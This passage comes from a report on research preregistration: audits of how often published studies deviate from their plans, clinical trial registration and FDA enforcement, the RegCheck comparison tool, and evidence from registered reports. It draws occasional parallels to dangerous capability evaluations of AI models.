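An earlier draft of the audit was harsher. According to Heirene and colleagues, it found that all 27 studies deviated from their plans and that 26 had undeclared deviations. Before publication, Claesen and colleagues cut the points of comparison from eight to six because they could not interpret two of them consistently. They also showed their codings to the papers' authors, as a journal reviewer had suggested, and every author whose study was in the comparison replied.

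As a result, Claesen and colleagues changed 14 of their 162 codings. They changed eleven from an undisclosed deviation to no deviation, often because the coders had misread something, such as a rule for when to stop recruiting. They changed the other three from no deviation to an undisclosed deviation. The overall result barely changed, but about 9 percent of the codings had been wrong, and most of these errors had counted against the researchers. Audits that do not consult the original authors probably contain similar errors.

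Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential of Preregistration in Psychology*, examined a much larger sample of 300 studies. According to a conference summary, *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, the studies came from 40 journals and had earned a badge or a competition prize between 2017 and 2020. The team assessed whether another researcher could carry out each study from the plan alone (producibility) and whether the paper was consistent with the plan. Plans often lacked the necessary detail, and papers frequently deviated from them without disclosing it. Plans written with more comprehensive templates were usually more producible. Replications did no better than original studies, although a replication team already has a published method to copy.

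The same group also checked hypotheses in a larger set of 459 preregistered studies. More than half of the articles left out a registered hypothesis or added a new one, as the Association for Psychological Science reports in *When Things Don’t Go According to Plan*.

Gambling research is a closer parallel to AI developers testing their own models, because the gambling industry often funds it. Some researchers have proposed preregistration as a guard against bias in industry-supported work. Heirene and colleagues found 53 gambling preregistrations from 2017 to 2020, 20 of which had led to an article or preprint. They used a 32-item checklist to compare these 20 articles with the preregistered plans. Thirteen of the 20 had undeclared deviations, and the average was 2.25 per article.

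That rate is lower than in *Psychological Science*, but Heirene and colleagues could not judge adherence for about 41 percent of the scores because the plan, or both the plan and the paper, lacked the necessary information. Some of those scores may involve further deviations.

Clayson, Carbine and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report of preregistration practices in studies of electroencephalogram (EEG)*, audited studies of the brain's electrical activity. They found 385 preregistered studies and registered reports, of which 92 had led to published papers. They compared each paper with its plan on eight criteria, including the research question, the sample size and the exclusion rules. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that only 15 of the 92 papers (16 percent) matched their plans fully. On average, papers matched 60 percent of what the researchers had registered. The audit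 was itself a registered report, and Clayson and colleagues disclosed their own deviations from its plan.

The meta-analyses had the highest rate of deviation. All 100 deviated from their plans, with a median of nine deviations each, of which eight were undisclosed. These numbers are high partly because Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues counted decisions that the plan had not mentioned, as well as planned decisions that researchers changed or dropped from the paper. About two-thirds of the meta-analyses deviated in how they checked for publication bias, the tendency of disappointing results to go unpublished. Most of those researchers had not broken a commitment, because their plans had not mentioned publication bias.

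Ofosu and Posner could compare about 93 plans in economics and political science with a finished paper. More than a third of the papers left out at least one registered hypothesis. Eighteen percent included tests of unregistered hypotheses, and in 82 percent of those the authors did not disclose this.

The audits used different counting rules, which affects comparisons of these rates across fields. Claesen and colleagues excluded the least detailed plans and gave the rest the benefit of the doubt, whereas Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues counted omissions from the plan against the researchers. The 84 percent for brain-recording studies covers all papers that did not fully match their plans, whether or not the authors disclosed the difference. Still, no audit that looked for undisclosed deviations found them to be rare.

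### Which parts change most

In the *Psychological Science* studies, researchers departed most often from the planned analysis (18 of 27 studies), the exclusion rules (17) and the sample size (11). Sample sizes usually differed slightly from the plan and were more often too large than too small. One team had planned to test 80 children, recruited one extra by mistake and disclosed the mistake. Researchers fully disclosed changes to the sample size in six of 11 studies, but changes to the exclusion rules in only five of 17 and changes to the analysis in only five of 18.

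Those less visible changes can affect the result more. In twelve studies, researchers applied at least one unregistered exclusion rule. Fourteen included unplanned analyses without labelling them as exploratory, and seven used a different statistical model from the planned one. Van den Akker and colleagues also found inconsistencies mainly in data collection, statistical models and exclusion rules, and fewer in how researchers measured their variables.

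Among the meta-analyses, 87 percent deviated from their plans in additional analyses, such as checks for outliers. Just over half changed the criteria for including studies, and about a third changed the outcomes of interest. Researchers disclosed about a quarter of their changes to the inclusion criteria. They never disclosed changes to how they searched the literature, which can affect which studies are found.

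Researchers seem to stick most closely to decisions they have to make before they start, such as what to measure, and to change more of what they can still adjust once data arrive. If dangerous capability evaluations follow the same pattern, evaluators will mostly run the tasks they registered but depart from their plans in which tasks they discard as faulty, which attempts they count and how they turn the attempts into a score.

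### How much a deviation matters

None of these audits measured how much the deviations changed the results. Claesen and colleagues treated all deviations as equal and did not claim that anyone had hidden them deliberately. In one study they audited, the researchers excluded four participants who had clearly not followed the instructions, although the plan had no rule for this. The researchers disclosed the change and reported that including the four made no difference.

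Agreement with a plan is also weak evidence that a study is unbiased. The plan may be too vague to rule anything out, or the researchers may have edited it to match what they had already done. Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues found more than one version of the plan for 62 of their 100 meta-analyses. In 35 cases, researchers had updated the plan after completing the study or submitting it to a journal, and the auditors ignored those late versions. In the other 27, the auditors used the last version from before the data analysis, so they could have missed earlier edits of this kind. They also excluded any meta-analysis registered less than a month before it was submitted. A registry for capability evaluations would need to keep every version and show which one was in force when the first score appeared.

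Deciding what counts as a deviation takes judgement. The coders for Bakker and colleagues gave the same score about 75 percent of the time before discussion. For the meta-analyses, agreement ranged from 76 to 100 percent across items and was only moderate for apparently simple matters, such as whether the objectives had changed. Even after corresponding with the original authors, Claesen and colleagues disagreed with them on eight codings, six of which concerned sample size. Some authors argued that the difference was too small to count, and one explained that online recruitment platforms always overshoot slightly.

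The samples are unusual too. Researchers who earned badges and prizes had volunteered for scrutiny, and many were early adopters still learning how to write a plan. Ordinary preregistrations could be worse because their authors care less, or better because the practice has matured. Heirene and colleagues found that between 2017 and 2020 plans became more specific and papers followed them more closely, but Van den Akker and colleagues, with a much larger sample, found no difference over time.

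These audits also miss studies that never produced a paper. Clayson and colleagues found 293 registrations without one, though some of those studies may still be under way. The registry does show that these studies exist. Nobody could have found the deviations without a plan to compare with the paper, so a high rate does not mean that preregistered studies are less reliable than unregistered ones. Comparing the results of the two groups requires a different kind of study.

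### Why researchers leave changes out

Many of the explanations that authors gave Claesen and colleagues were mundane. Some had made changes because journal reviewers asked for them. Others had typing errors in the plan, or left out details they considered too routine. Several regarded removing duplicate IP addresses from an online survey as standard practice, so they left it out of the plan or the paper.

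Clayson told The Transmitter that researchers short of time probably do not prioritise reporting small changes, especially if they expect no effect on the result. Clayson's earlier study of 150 brain-recording papers from 2011 to 2017 supports this. It found that researchers included 63 percent of the information that reporting guidelines recommend. That is close to the 60 percent match between papers and plans, which suggests that much of the problem is careless reporting in general.

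An audit cannot show whether researchers hid a failed prediction or forgot to mention a change. In psychology, innocent explanations may well account for most cases. They are less reassuring in a dangerous capability evaluation, where an innocent omission can still lead evaluators to wrongly rule out a capability.

Researchers also have little reason to expect anyone to check their papers against their preregistrations. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of PLOS articles which suggests that very few editors and reviewers look at preregistrations during peer review. In a survey of reviewers for medical journals, only about a third had looked at a trial registry in the previous two years. Comparing a long preregistration with a long paper is slow, and Cummins and colleagues think some authors do not know they have deviated from their plans.

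Editors gave a more favourable account when Willroth and Atherton surveyed 34 of them at psychology journals. They said they personally checked papers against plans about 65 percent of the time, although 35 percent said they had no formal way of checking for deviations. They also said that a reported deviation would not much change their view of a manuscript, but that they would react badly if they discovered an unreported one during review. This gives authors an incentive to disclose deviations only if they expect a check.

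### Deviation tables and stricter journal rules

Willroth and Atherton designed a table to make disclosing deviations routine. For each one, authors enter the original plan, what they did instead, the type of deviation, the reason, when they made the change and how it affects the interpretation of the results. Steps the plan never covered go in a separate table. The surveyed editors said, on average, that they would probably support requiring authors to report deviations this way.

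*Psychological Science* awarded 296 preregistration badges through 2022 but has since dropped the badge. The journal had given it to any paper with a plan, however little the plan contained. Authors must now state which parts of each study they preregistered and whether they deviated. The journal strongly encourages them to fill in Willroth and Atherton's table. Its editors and reviewers consider how much each deviation or unregistered step raises the risk of bias.

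The journal examines studies without a plan as closely as those with one. Its editor, Simine Vazire, explains that researchers would otherwise have a reason not to preregister, since a plan exposes them to criticism that others escape. Similarly, an AI company that registers its evaluations and publishes its deviations may look less careful than a competitor that registers nothing, unless regulators and the public judge both by the same standard.

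These rules are too new for the audits above to show whether they work. They also rely on authors to notice and report their own changes. Claesen and colleagues recommend that reviewers compare papers with plans. They suspect that registered reports, which require referees to make this comparison, work better than disclosure by authors. The brain-recording audit gives some reason for caution because its sample included registered reports, but the overall rate does not show how those reports did on their own.

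### RegCheck

RegCheck, a free tool developed by Cummins and colleagues at the University of Bern, uses language models to speed up the comparison of preregistered plans with published papers. The software first converts the plan and the paper into clean text. The user then chooses what to compare, such as sample size or the main outcome. For each item, the software searches both documents for the most relevant passages. A language model then reads those passages and gives one of three verdicts: a deviation, no deviation or insufficient evidence. The report shows the passages next to the verdict so that the user can check it.

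If someone uploads both documents to a chatbot, the answer might depend heavily on how they phrase the request. Cummins and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding or removing a colon in the required output format changed language models' accuracy on a classification task by up to 76 percentage points. RegCheck uses fixed instructions and normally judges each item separately, so that a mistake about the hypotheses doesn't affect the judgement of the analysis. A version that runs on the user's own computer can also repeat the judgement several times and take the most common verdict.

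Cummins and colleagues illustrate the tool with an invented diabetes trial. Its researchers register the average change in blood sugar as the main outcome, but report the share of patients whose blood sugar fell below a target. They also raise the exclusion cutoff for kidney function from 30 to 45. The tool flags both changes, the second of which a tired reviewer could easily miss.

RegCheck's accuracy has not yet been measured. In July 2026, Cummins and colleagues reported that it seemed generally very accurate in their own testing and had caught deviations that team members had missed. They also warned that it produces both false positives and false negatives, and they were still comparing it with human coders in psychology, medicine and economics. They want RegCheck to agree with human coders at least as well as the coders agree with each other. Given how often coders disagree, a tool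 could meet that standard and still be wrong fairly often. The team also plans to test it on artificial documents with deliberate inconsistencies, where the right answer is known.

Even an imperfect tool could be useful where nobody would otherwise check. Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, already requires review authors to compare trials with their registrations. Cummins said in *Transparency in clinical trials*, an article in the University of Bern's magazine uniAKTUELL, that they rarely do so because it takes too long. RegCheck will become part of a Cochrane-endorsed checklist for these reviews, and reviewers will still make the final judgement. Scienceverse, another project that automates checks on papers, has worked on the narrower task of comparing planned and achieved sample sizes.

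Because RegCheck can run entirely on a local computer, an AI developer or an outside auditor could use it to compare a confidential evaluation plan with a confidential report. The comparison would catch a changed threshold, a missing task or a new scoring rule if the plan was specific enough for the report to contradict it. It could not detect an evaluation that someone ran but left out of both documents, and an auditor would need a run log to find one.

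## Clinical trials, where the law requires registration

Drug trials are the closest precedent for preregistering dangerous capability evaluations. A drug company tests its own product, has a lot of money at stake, and sends the results to a regulator that decides whether the company may sell the drug. US law has required companies to register most such trials since 2007, whereas psychologists and economists mostly register their plans by choice.

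A drug company wants a trial to show that its drug works, while an AI developer usually wants an evaluation to rule out a dangerous capability, which is more like finding that a drug has no serious side effects. Most research on trial registration concerns claims of benefit, so it is better evidence of whether sponsors keep to a plan than of how they would distort a safety test.

### What the law requires, and who complies

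The public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. In 2005, an international committee of medical journal editors made advance registration a condition of publication. Thousands of journals now claim to follow that policy, according to *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (TARG Meta-Research Group, 2023). A full registration must include the condition and treatment under study, the main rules on who can take part, the sample size, the primary outcomes (the measurements that decide whether the trial succeeded) and the key secondary outcomes.

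The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors to register most drug and device trials and to report results within one year of the primary completion date, which is when researchers collect the last data on the primary outcome. Sponsors must report good and bad results alike, whether or not the product reaches the market, according to *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026), a guide for sponsors by the law firm Foley & Lardner.

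Many sponsors miss the deadline. On 30 March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that these were 29.6 percent of the trials the agency analysed, though the agency did not disclose what period it had examined. The true share may be somewhat lower, since Clinical Trials Arena's *FDA cracks down on sponsor and researchers failure to publish trial data* notes that some sponsors may have submitted results that had not yet passed the registry's quality check.

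The FDA can punish sponsors for this but almost never does. It first sends a warning called a pre-notice and can then issue a formal notice of noncompliance. If the sponsor does nothing for another 30 days, the agency can seek fines of more than $10,000 a day. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* counts 232 pre-notices since 2013, eight formal notices and no fines. The FDA's own list, *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*, also showed eight notices and no fines in July 2026. Six of those entries include a response letter, dated between three and a half and ten months after the notice. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting* that the agency sent two more notices in October 2026, to Duchesnay and Addex.

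The nonprofit Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to impose fines. The agency agreed to publish its pre-notices but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial transparency, argues in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* that most recipients of the March reminder had never heard from the FDA about this duty.

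Sponsors seem more likely to complete a study and publish its results when the FDA asks for that particular study. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* describes research on follow-up studies that the agency assigns when it approves a drug. Companies completed these for nearly nine in ten drugs and published the great majority of the results. These companies already had a drug on the market, so they probably had more to lose by ignoring the agency.

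### How often published outcomes differ from registered ones

The TARG group pooled 89 articles that compared registrations or protocols with publications, nearly all of them in medicine. It estimated that 29 to 37 percent of studies had at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome and 50 to 75 percent had at least one in a secondary outcome. The articles varied so much that a new audit could plausibly find primary outcome discrepancies in 10 to 68 percent of its studies.

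Some of the changes are large. For example, researchers testing an ultrasound treatment for tremor registered the severity of complications as their primary outcome and tremor improvement as a secondary one. In their paper, they made tremor improvement the primary outcome, and auditors recorded the safety outcome as omitted.

The group wanted to count undisclosed discrepancies but could not, because 57 of the 89 articles did not report how many studies had disclosed their changes. The headline figures therefore include some disclosed changes, though probably not many. In the 21 articles with usable data, an estimated 4 to 19 percent of the studies with an outcome discrepancy disclosed one.

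Thirty-five articles also failed to report which version of the registration they had used, which matters because sponsors can edit their entries during a trial. Audits that used the latest version seemed to find fewer discrepancies than audits that used the original, but the difference could be due to chance.

It is less clear how much these changes bias the results. Between 49 and 66 percent of the discrepancies favoured a statistically significant result, but trials with a discrepancy were no more likely to report significant results than trials without one. Industry-funded trials were less likely than others to have a discrepancy. This may be because companies stay closer to the plan when they expect a regulator to read it, but the review did not test that explanation.

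There is little sign that the 2007 law reduced the problem. Jones, Keil and colleagues reviewed 27 audits in *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (2015) and found a median rate of primary outcome discrepancies of 31 percent. The median was 38 percent in the eight audits that covered only trials published after 2007. Many of those trials must have started before the law changed, so this is a weak test of the law.

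Journals do not reliably enforce their own rule either. Scott, Rucklidge and Mulder (2015), in *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials*, examined five psychiatry journals that require registration in advance. Of the 181 trials subject to the rule, 21 were unregistered and 61 were registered late. Half of the late registrations came a year or more after the trial began.

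### How journals responded to corrections

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, tested whether leading journals would correct misreported outcomes. They checked every trial that five medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard that lets researchers change their outcomes if the paper discloses and explains the change.

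For each trial, the team took the list of outcomes from a protocol that predated the trial, or from the registry if no such protocol was public. They then searched the paper for each outcome. If they found undeclared changes, they sent the journal a letter for publication, generally within two weeks.

The 67 trials had 97 registered or planned primary outcomes. The papers left out 19 of these and reported another four only as secondary outcomes. Of 818 secondary outcomes, 367 were missing. The papers also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87 percent) needed a correction letter.

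| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 47% | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |
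| All | 67 | 76% | 55% | 5.4 | 23 of 58 |

The *BMJ* published the letters it received only as online comments, though it issued a formal correction to one trial. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish a letter.

The *New England Journal* replied that interested readers could compare the documents for themselves, which took the COMPare team one to seven hours per trial. Both the *New England Journal* and *JAMA* said they lacked the space to report every outcome, but their papers included undeclared new outcomes. *JAMA* also said that inaccurate registrations were more a matter for those who oversee registries.

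The editors of *Annals* wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". They thought registry entries were often vague or outdated, so they preferred to rely on protocols. But none of their five trials had a public protocol from before the trial began. For one of the trials, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol.

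*Annals* also argued that the discrepancies it reviewed would not change how anyone interpreted the trials. That may often be true, because COMPare counted every outcome equally, regardless of importance, and omitting a minor secondary outcome may mislead nobody. But readers need to see a result to judge whether it matters.

The team's coding seems to have been accurate. The team published all its data and learned of two errors among 756 discrepancies. The *New England Journal* disputed several findings on one trial, but in one case its editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended.

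Peer reviewers could catch these changes before publication, but only about a third consult the registry. *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process* (Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud, 2013) surveyed 676 people who had reviewed a trial report in the previous two years. Of the 386 who said they had not checked the registry, about a third said the manuscript gave no registration number, a third said they lacked time, and a quarter said they did not think the information was useful. Thirteen assumed the journal had already checked.

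Only 7 percent of respondents thought peer reviewers should be responsible for checking whether a trial was registered, and most preferred to leave it to an editor. Of those who had consulted the registry, 89 percent said they mentioned discrepancies in their review, but only 20 percent advised the editor not to accept the paper.

Most respondents who wanted reviewers to make these checks thought a direct link to the registry entry would help. A later trial tested a similar remedy, sending registration details to peer reviewers, and found no effect on discrepancies, according to the TARG group. Giving reviewers the plan may do little when nobody has to act on a mismatch.

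### Large heart trials before and after 2000

Audits of discrepancies do not show whether registration changes what trials find. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked for such a change in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered before publication, and 17 of them (57 percent) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 trials published in 2000 or later were registered before publication, and only two (8 percent) reported such a benefit.

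Kaplan and Irvin think registration may explain part of the fall because it stopped researchers from choosing their primary outcome after seeing the results. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers could have made those measures their primary outcomes, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

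They also considered other explanations for the fall. In each period, about 60 percent of trials used a placebo, so the later drugs were not being compared with stronger treatments. Selective publication is also unlikely to explain the fall, because most of the institute's large trials are published whatever their results, and leaving failures unpublished would have raised the success rate.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall, and other possible explanations are harder to rule out. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80 percent of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

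The funding dates also make it unclear whether registration caused the low success rate. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded before the registry opened in 2000, and only one of those 18 showed a benefit. Registering partway through may have stopped researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but the low rate could equally reflect something else that had changed about trials by the 1990s.

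The primary outcomes also changed. In roughly half of the earlier trials, the primary outcome was a measure such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, which a drug can improve without preventing illness. Only four of the later trials used such a measure. This change does not explain the whole fall, because among trials that counted deaths or illness, about half of the earlier ones showed a benefit, compared with one of the 21 later ones.

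Registration could still account for much of the difference, but 55 trials from two eras are not enough to separate its effect from that of everything else that changed.

### Antidepressant trials in journals and at the FDA

Research on antidepressants avoids this problem by comparing two accounts of the same trials. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles with the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 drugs that the agency later approved.

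A company that wants approval must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application. The protocol must state exactly how the researchers will collect and analyse the data. The company must then report the results of that analysis and hand over the raw data for FDA statisticians to check. This registration is separate from the public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, and existed long before it.

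| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's judgement | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have thought 94 percent of the trials were positive, but according to the FDA, 51 percent were. In 11 papers, the researchers highlighted a positive result as if it were the primary outcome. Nine left out the planned primary outcome, which was not significant, and the other two gave it less prominence.

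The published papers also made the drugs look about a third more effective. The average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the papers and 0.31 in the FDA's data. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies and authors had held back the disappointing trials or journals had rejected them.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the study under the same title, using 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of these trials positive, and journals reported all 15 as positive. Of the other 15, seven (47 percent) appeared in journals with conclusions that matched the FDA's, up from 11 percent for the older drugs. Journal articles overstated the average benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10 for the older drugs.

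Six of the remaining eight trials never appeared in a journal. The other two appeared only in a paper that combined them and used a different method from the planned primary analysis to account for patients who dropped out. The combined result was statistically significant, but it would not have been with the planned method.

Public registration may have contributed to the improvement. All 22 of the newer trials with a public registry number were published in a journal, compared with two of the eight without one. But the unregistered trials may have been older, from a time when companies felt less pressure to publish. Still, a trial with a public entry is harder to hide. The two combined trials both had registry numbers, but registration did not prevent the change of analysis.

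These comparisons cover only whether the drugs worked. Turner's group had previously found that papers on the older antidepressants often reported serious side effects incompletely and in ways that didn't match the FDA's information. Dangerous capabilities are more like side effects than like benefits, because the company would rather not find them.

### Why the FDA's copy of the plan has more force

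The FDA has had little success in getting sponsors to post results on the public registry, because it has never imposed the fine for failing to do so. Turner and colleagues cite an estimate that uncollected fines had passed $5 billion by the time of their update. The agency does obtain full results from companies that apply to sell a drug, because an applicant that withholds data risks not getting approval.

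Turner and colleagues attribute the FDA's more complete record to its receiving protocols before studies begin, which prevents companies from hiding a study or switching its outcomes. It also matters that the FDA sees all the results, compares them with the plan, and can refuse approval. Journal editors can also look up a plan that predates the trial, but they see only the results that authors choose to submit, and the COMPare letters suggest that many editors do not enforce the plan even when someone points out a mismatch.

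This arrangement helped doctors and patients less. For eight of the older drugs, Turner and colleagues had to rely on FDA reviews that other researchers had obtained through freedom-of-information requests, while anyone could read the more flattering papers. If a regulator kept AI evaluation plans and results confidential, it could make a sound decision about a model while the public relied on the developer's account.

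A drug trial needs patients, doctors and usually an ethics board, so many people outside the company know that it took place. This helps the FDA, but the same would not automatically be true for AI. An automated evaluation may leave no trace outside the developer's computers, so a regulator would also need a run log that the developer could not edit.

The burden of proof also falls on the drug company. If it submits no trials, or trials too small to show a benefit, it does not get approval. If an AI developer may release a model unless someone shows it is dangerous, a missing or weak evaluation helps the developer. A regulator's copy of the plan would have the same force only if the developer had to wait for approval before releasing the model.

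## Whether preregistration and registered reports change results

Turner and colleagues could measure bias in the antidepressant papers because the FDA had fuller records of the same trials. Most fields have no such records, so researchers compare the results of preregistered studies with those of other studies. Registered reports contain far fewer positive findings than ordinary papers. Studies with an ordinary preregistration, which nobody reviews in advance, differ much less from unregistered work, and in the most closely matched comparison they barely differ. Preregistration therefore probably does little by itself. The promise to publish a registered report and the editor's power to enforce its plan seem to matter more, though researchers did not randomly assign studies to formats in any of these comparisons.

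### Positive results in registered reports

In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 psychology registered reports published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. They counted a paper's result as positive if its authors concluded that the data at least partly supported the first hypothesis. Results were positive in 96 percent of the ordinary papers but only 44 percent of the registered reports.

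Allen and Mehler (2019), in *Open science challenges, benefits and tips in early career and beyond*, counted every clearly stated hypothesis in 113 registered reports from psychology and biomedicine. The data failed to support 60.5 percent of those hypotheses. They had no comparison group of their own, so they compared this figure with earlier estimates that 5 to 20 percent of findings in the ordinary literature are null. Their registered reports came from a list dated September 2018, and many were probably in Scheel's sample too, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other.

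Some of Scheel and colleagues' choices could have exaggerated the gap. They found the ordinary papers by searching for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis", and only three of the journals in their data published both kinds of paper. Researchers may also tend to put a successful hypothesis first in ordinary papers.

O'Mahony (2023) tried to avoid these problems in a doctoral thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*. O'Mahony matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period, as similar as possible in topic and design, and coded every hypothesis. Excluding papers with no hypothesis left 140 registered reports and 241 ordinary papers.

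In the average registered report, the data fully or partly supported 46 percent of the hypotheses, compared with 78 percent in the average ordinary paper. If only full support counts, the figures are 35 and 62 percent. These gaps of 32 and 27 percentage points are large, but smaller than the 52 points that Scheel and colleagues found.

### Other explanations for the gap

Replications, which repeat a published study, are common among registered reports and might fail more often than new research. In Allen and Mehler's sample, 66.0 percent of the hypotheses in replications were unsupported, compared with 54.5 percent in new research, a difference far too small to explain the gap. O'Mahony notes that Scheel's figure for registered reports is between 43 and 50 percent with or without replications.

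Even if replications explain the difference, their failures may point to unsound findings in ordinary papers. Replications usually test a finding that an ordinary paper has reported as positive. If such findings were sound and the replications large enough, most should succeed, but only about a third of the hypotheses in Allen and Mehler's replications were supported. Researchers may choose to replicate findings they already doubt, so this is not a fair sample of the literature.

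A second possibility is that researchers use registered reports for riskier hypotheses, because the journal will publish the paper even if the prediction fails. Simple arithmetic shows how much riskier the hypotheses would have to be. Let *h* be the share of hypotheses that are true. Suppose each test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect, which statisticians call its power, and a 5 percent chance of a false positive. With honest reporting, the share of positive results is

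0.80 × *h* + 0.05 × (1 − *h*)

O'Mahony found a 62 percent rate of full support in ordinary papers, which would require 76 percent of the hypotheses to be true. The 35 percent rate in registered reports would require 40 percent to be true. To account for the gap, researchers would have to pick hypotheses about half as likely to be true when they chose registered reports. That is possible, but it is a big change for papers in the same journals on similar topics. Registered reports also tend to face stricter demands on statistical power, which should have raised their success rate.

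The same formula limits how often honest researchers can find support for their hypotheses. Even if every hypothesis were true, tests with 80 percent power would support only 80 percent of them. Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026) make this point about sports science in *The Uptake of Preregistration, and Its Impact on the Proportion of Supported*. The 96 percent positive rate that Scheel and colleagues found in ordinary papers exceeds that limit, but they counted partial support as positive, which loosens it. A researcher who tests a true hypothesis with two independent measures, each with 80 percent power, will get at least one positive result 96 percent of the time. The rate in ordinary papers is suspicious, but it does not prove misconduct.

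Researchers who publish registered reports may also differ from those who publish standard articles. O'Mahony found few differences in author seniority, location or number, but could not measure how careful the researchers were. If careful researchers prefer registered reports, they might have reported more null results in any format.

Finally, the coders in both studies knew which papers were registered reports, and Lakens was an early promoter of the format. O'Mahony also developed the coding rules during the study and did not preregister the analysis. When a hypothesis is vague, a coder's expectations can affect whether they judge that the paper supports it.

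### Registered reports on psychic ability

Evidence from the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which published experiments on psychic ability and began using a similar format in 1976, avoids several of these problems. If psychic ability does not exist, every hypothesis in the journal was false, so authors could not have saved the ones more likely to be true for ordinary papers. An honest test at the usual significance threshold would then give a positive result about 5 percent of the time in either format.

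*Registered reports: an early example and analysis* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) examined 60 papers from the journal, 25 of them registered reports. A research assistant removed the page that identified each paper's format, and two of the authors then coded the results without knowing which papers were registered reports.

| | Registered reports | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 131 | 232 |
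| Significant results | 11 (8.4%) | 66 (28.4%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 4.0–16.8% | 21.5–36.4% |

The rate of positive results in the registered reports is consistent with chance. The rate in the other papers is several times what would be expected by chance, which suggests that flawed methods or selective reporting produced most of their positive results. Neither publication date nor the kind of psychic ability studied explained the difference.

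The authors still chose their own format, so the registered reports may simply have been better experiments. The journal is also small and its subject unusual. But this is the only one of these comparisons in which the coders were blind, and anyone who doubts psychic ability would expect a sound experiment to find no effect.

### How reviewers rated the papers

The registered report format could also reduce positive findings by making studies worse, because weak experiments miss real effects. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes how Soderberg and colleagues (2021) checked the quality of registered reports by asking 353 researchers to review 29 of them alongside 57 ordinary papers. The papers came from psychology and neuroscience and were paired by topic. In half of the pairs, the two papers also shared a lead author or a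 journal.

Reviewers rated each paper on 19 criteria, eight before they knew the results, seven after learning them and four after finishing the paper. If they had known the results from the start, they might have thought better of a method that had produced an exciting one. They rated registered reports much higher than ordinary papers for the rigour of the methods and analysis and for overall quality. They saw no difference in novelty or creativity, and ordinary papers did not score higher on any criterion.

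The ratings make it unlikely that registered reports find less because the work is sloppier. They do not show whether reviewing the plan improved the studies or whether the studies submitted as registered reports were already better. Pairing papers by the same author helps with that problem, but an author may still save the most careful project for a registered report.

Outside review does not seem to have made the hypotheses clearer. O'Mahony could clearly identify 69 percent of the hypotheses in the average registered report and 68 percent in the average ordinary paper. HARKing may explain this, since a hypothesis that an author writes to fit the results can look very precise. O'Mahony compared 12 papers of each kind and found signs of HARKing only in the ordinary ones, but that sample is tiny.

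### Preregistration without outside review

In *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) compared 93 preregistered psychology studies with 900 randomly chosen studies that had no preregistration. They identified each paper's main question from its title and abstract, then recorded the first result that addressed it. That result was significant in 64 percent of the preregistered studies and 79 percent of the others. The median effect was 0.16 with preregistration and 0.36 without it, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

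The preregistered studies had a median of 268 participants, three times as many as the others. Larger samples make it easier to reach significance, so the lower success rate probably reflects smaller effects.

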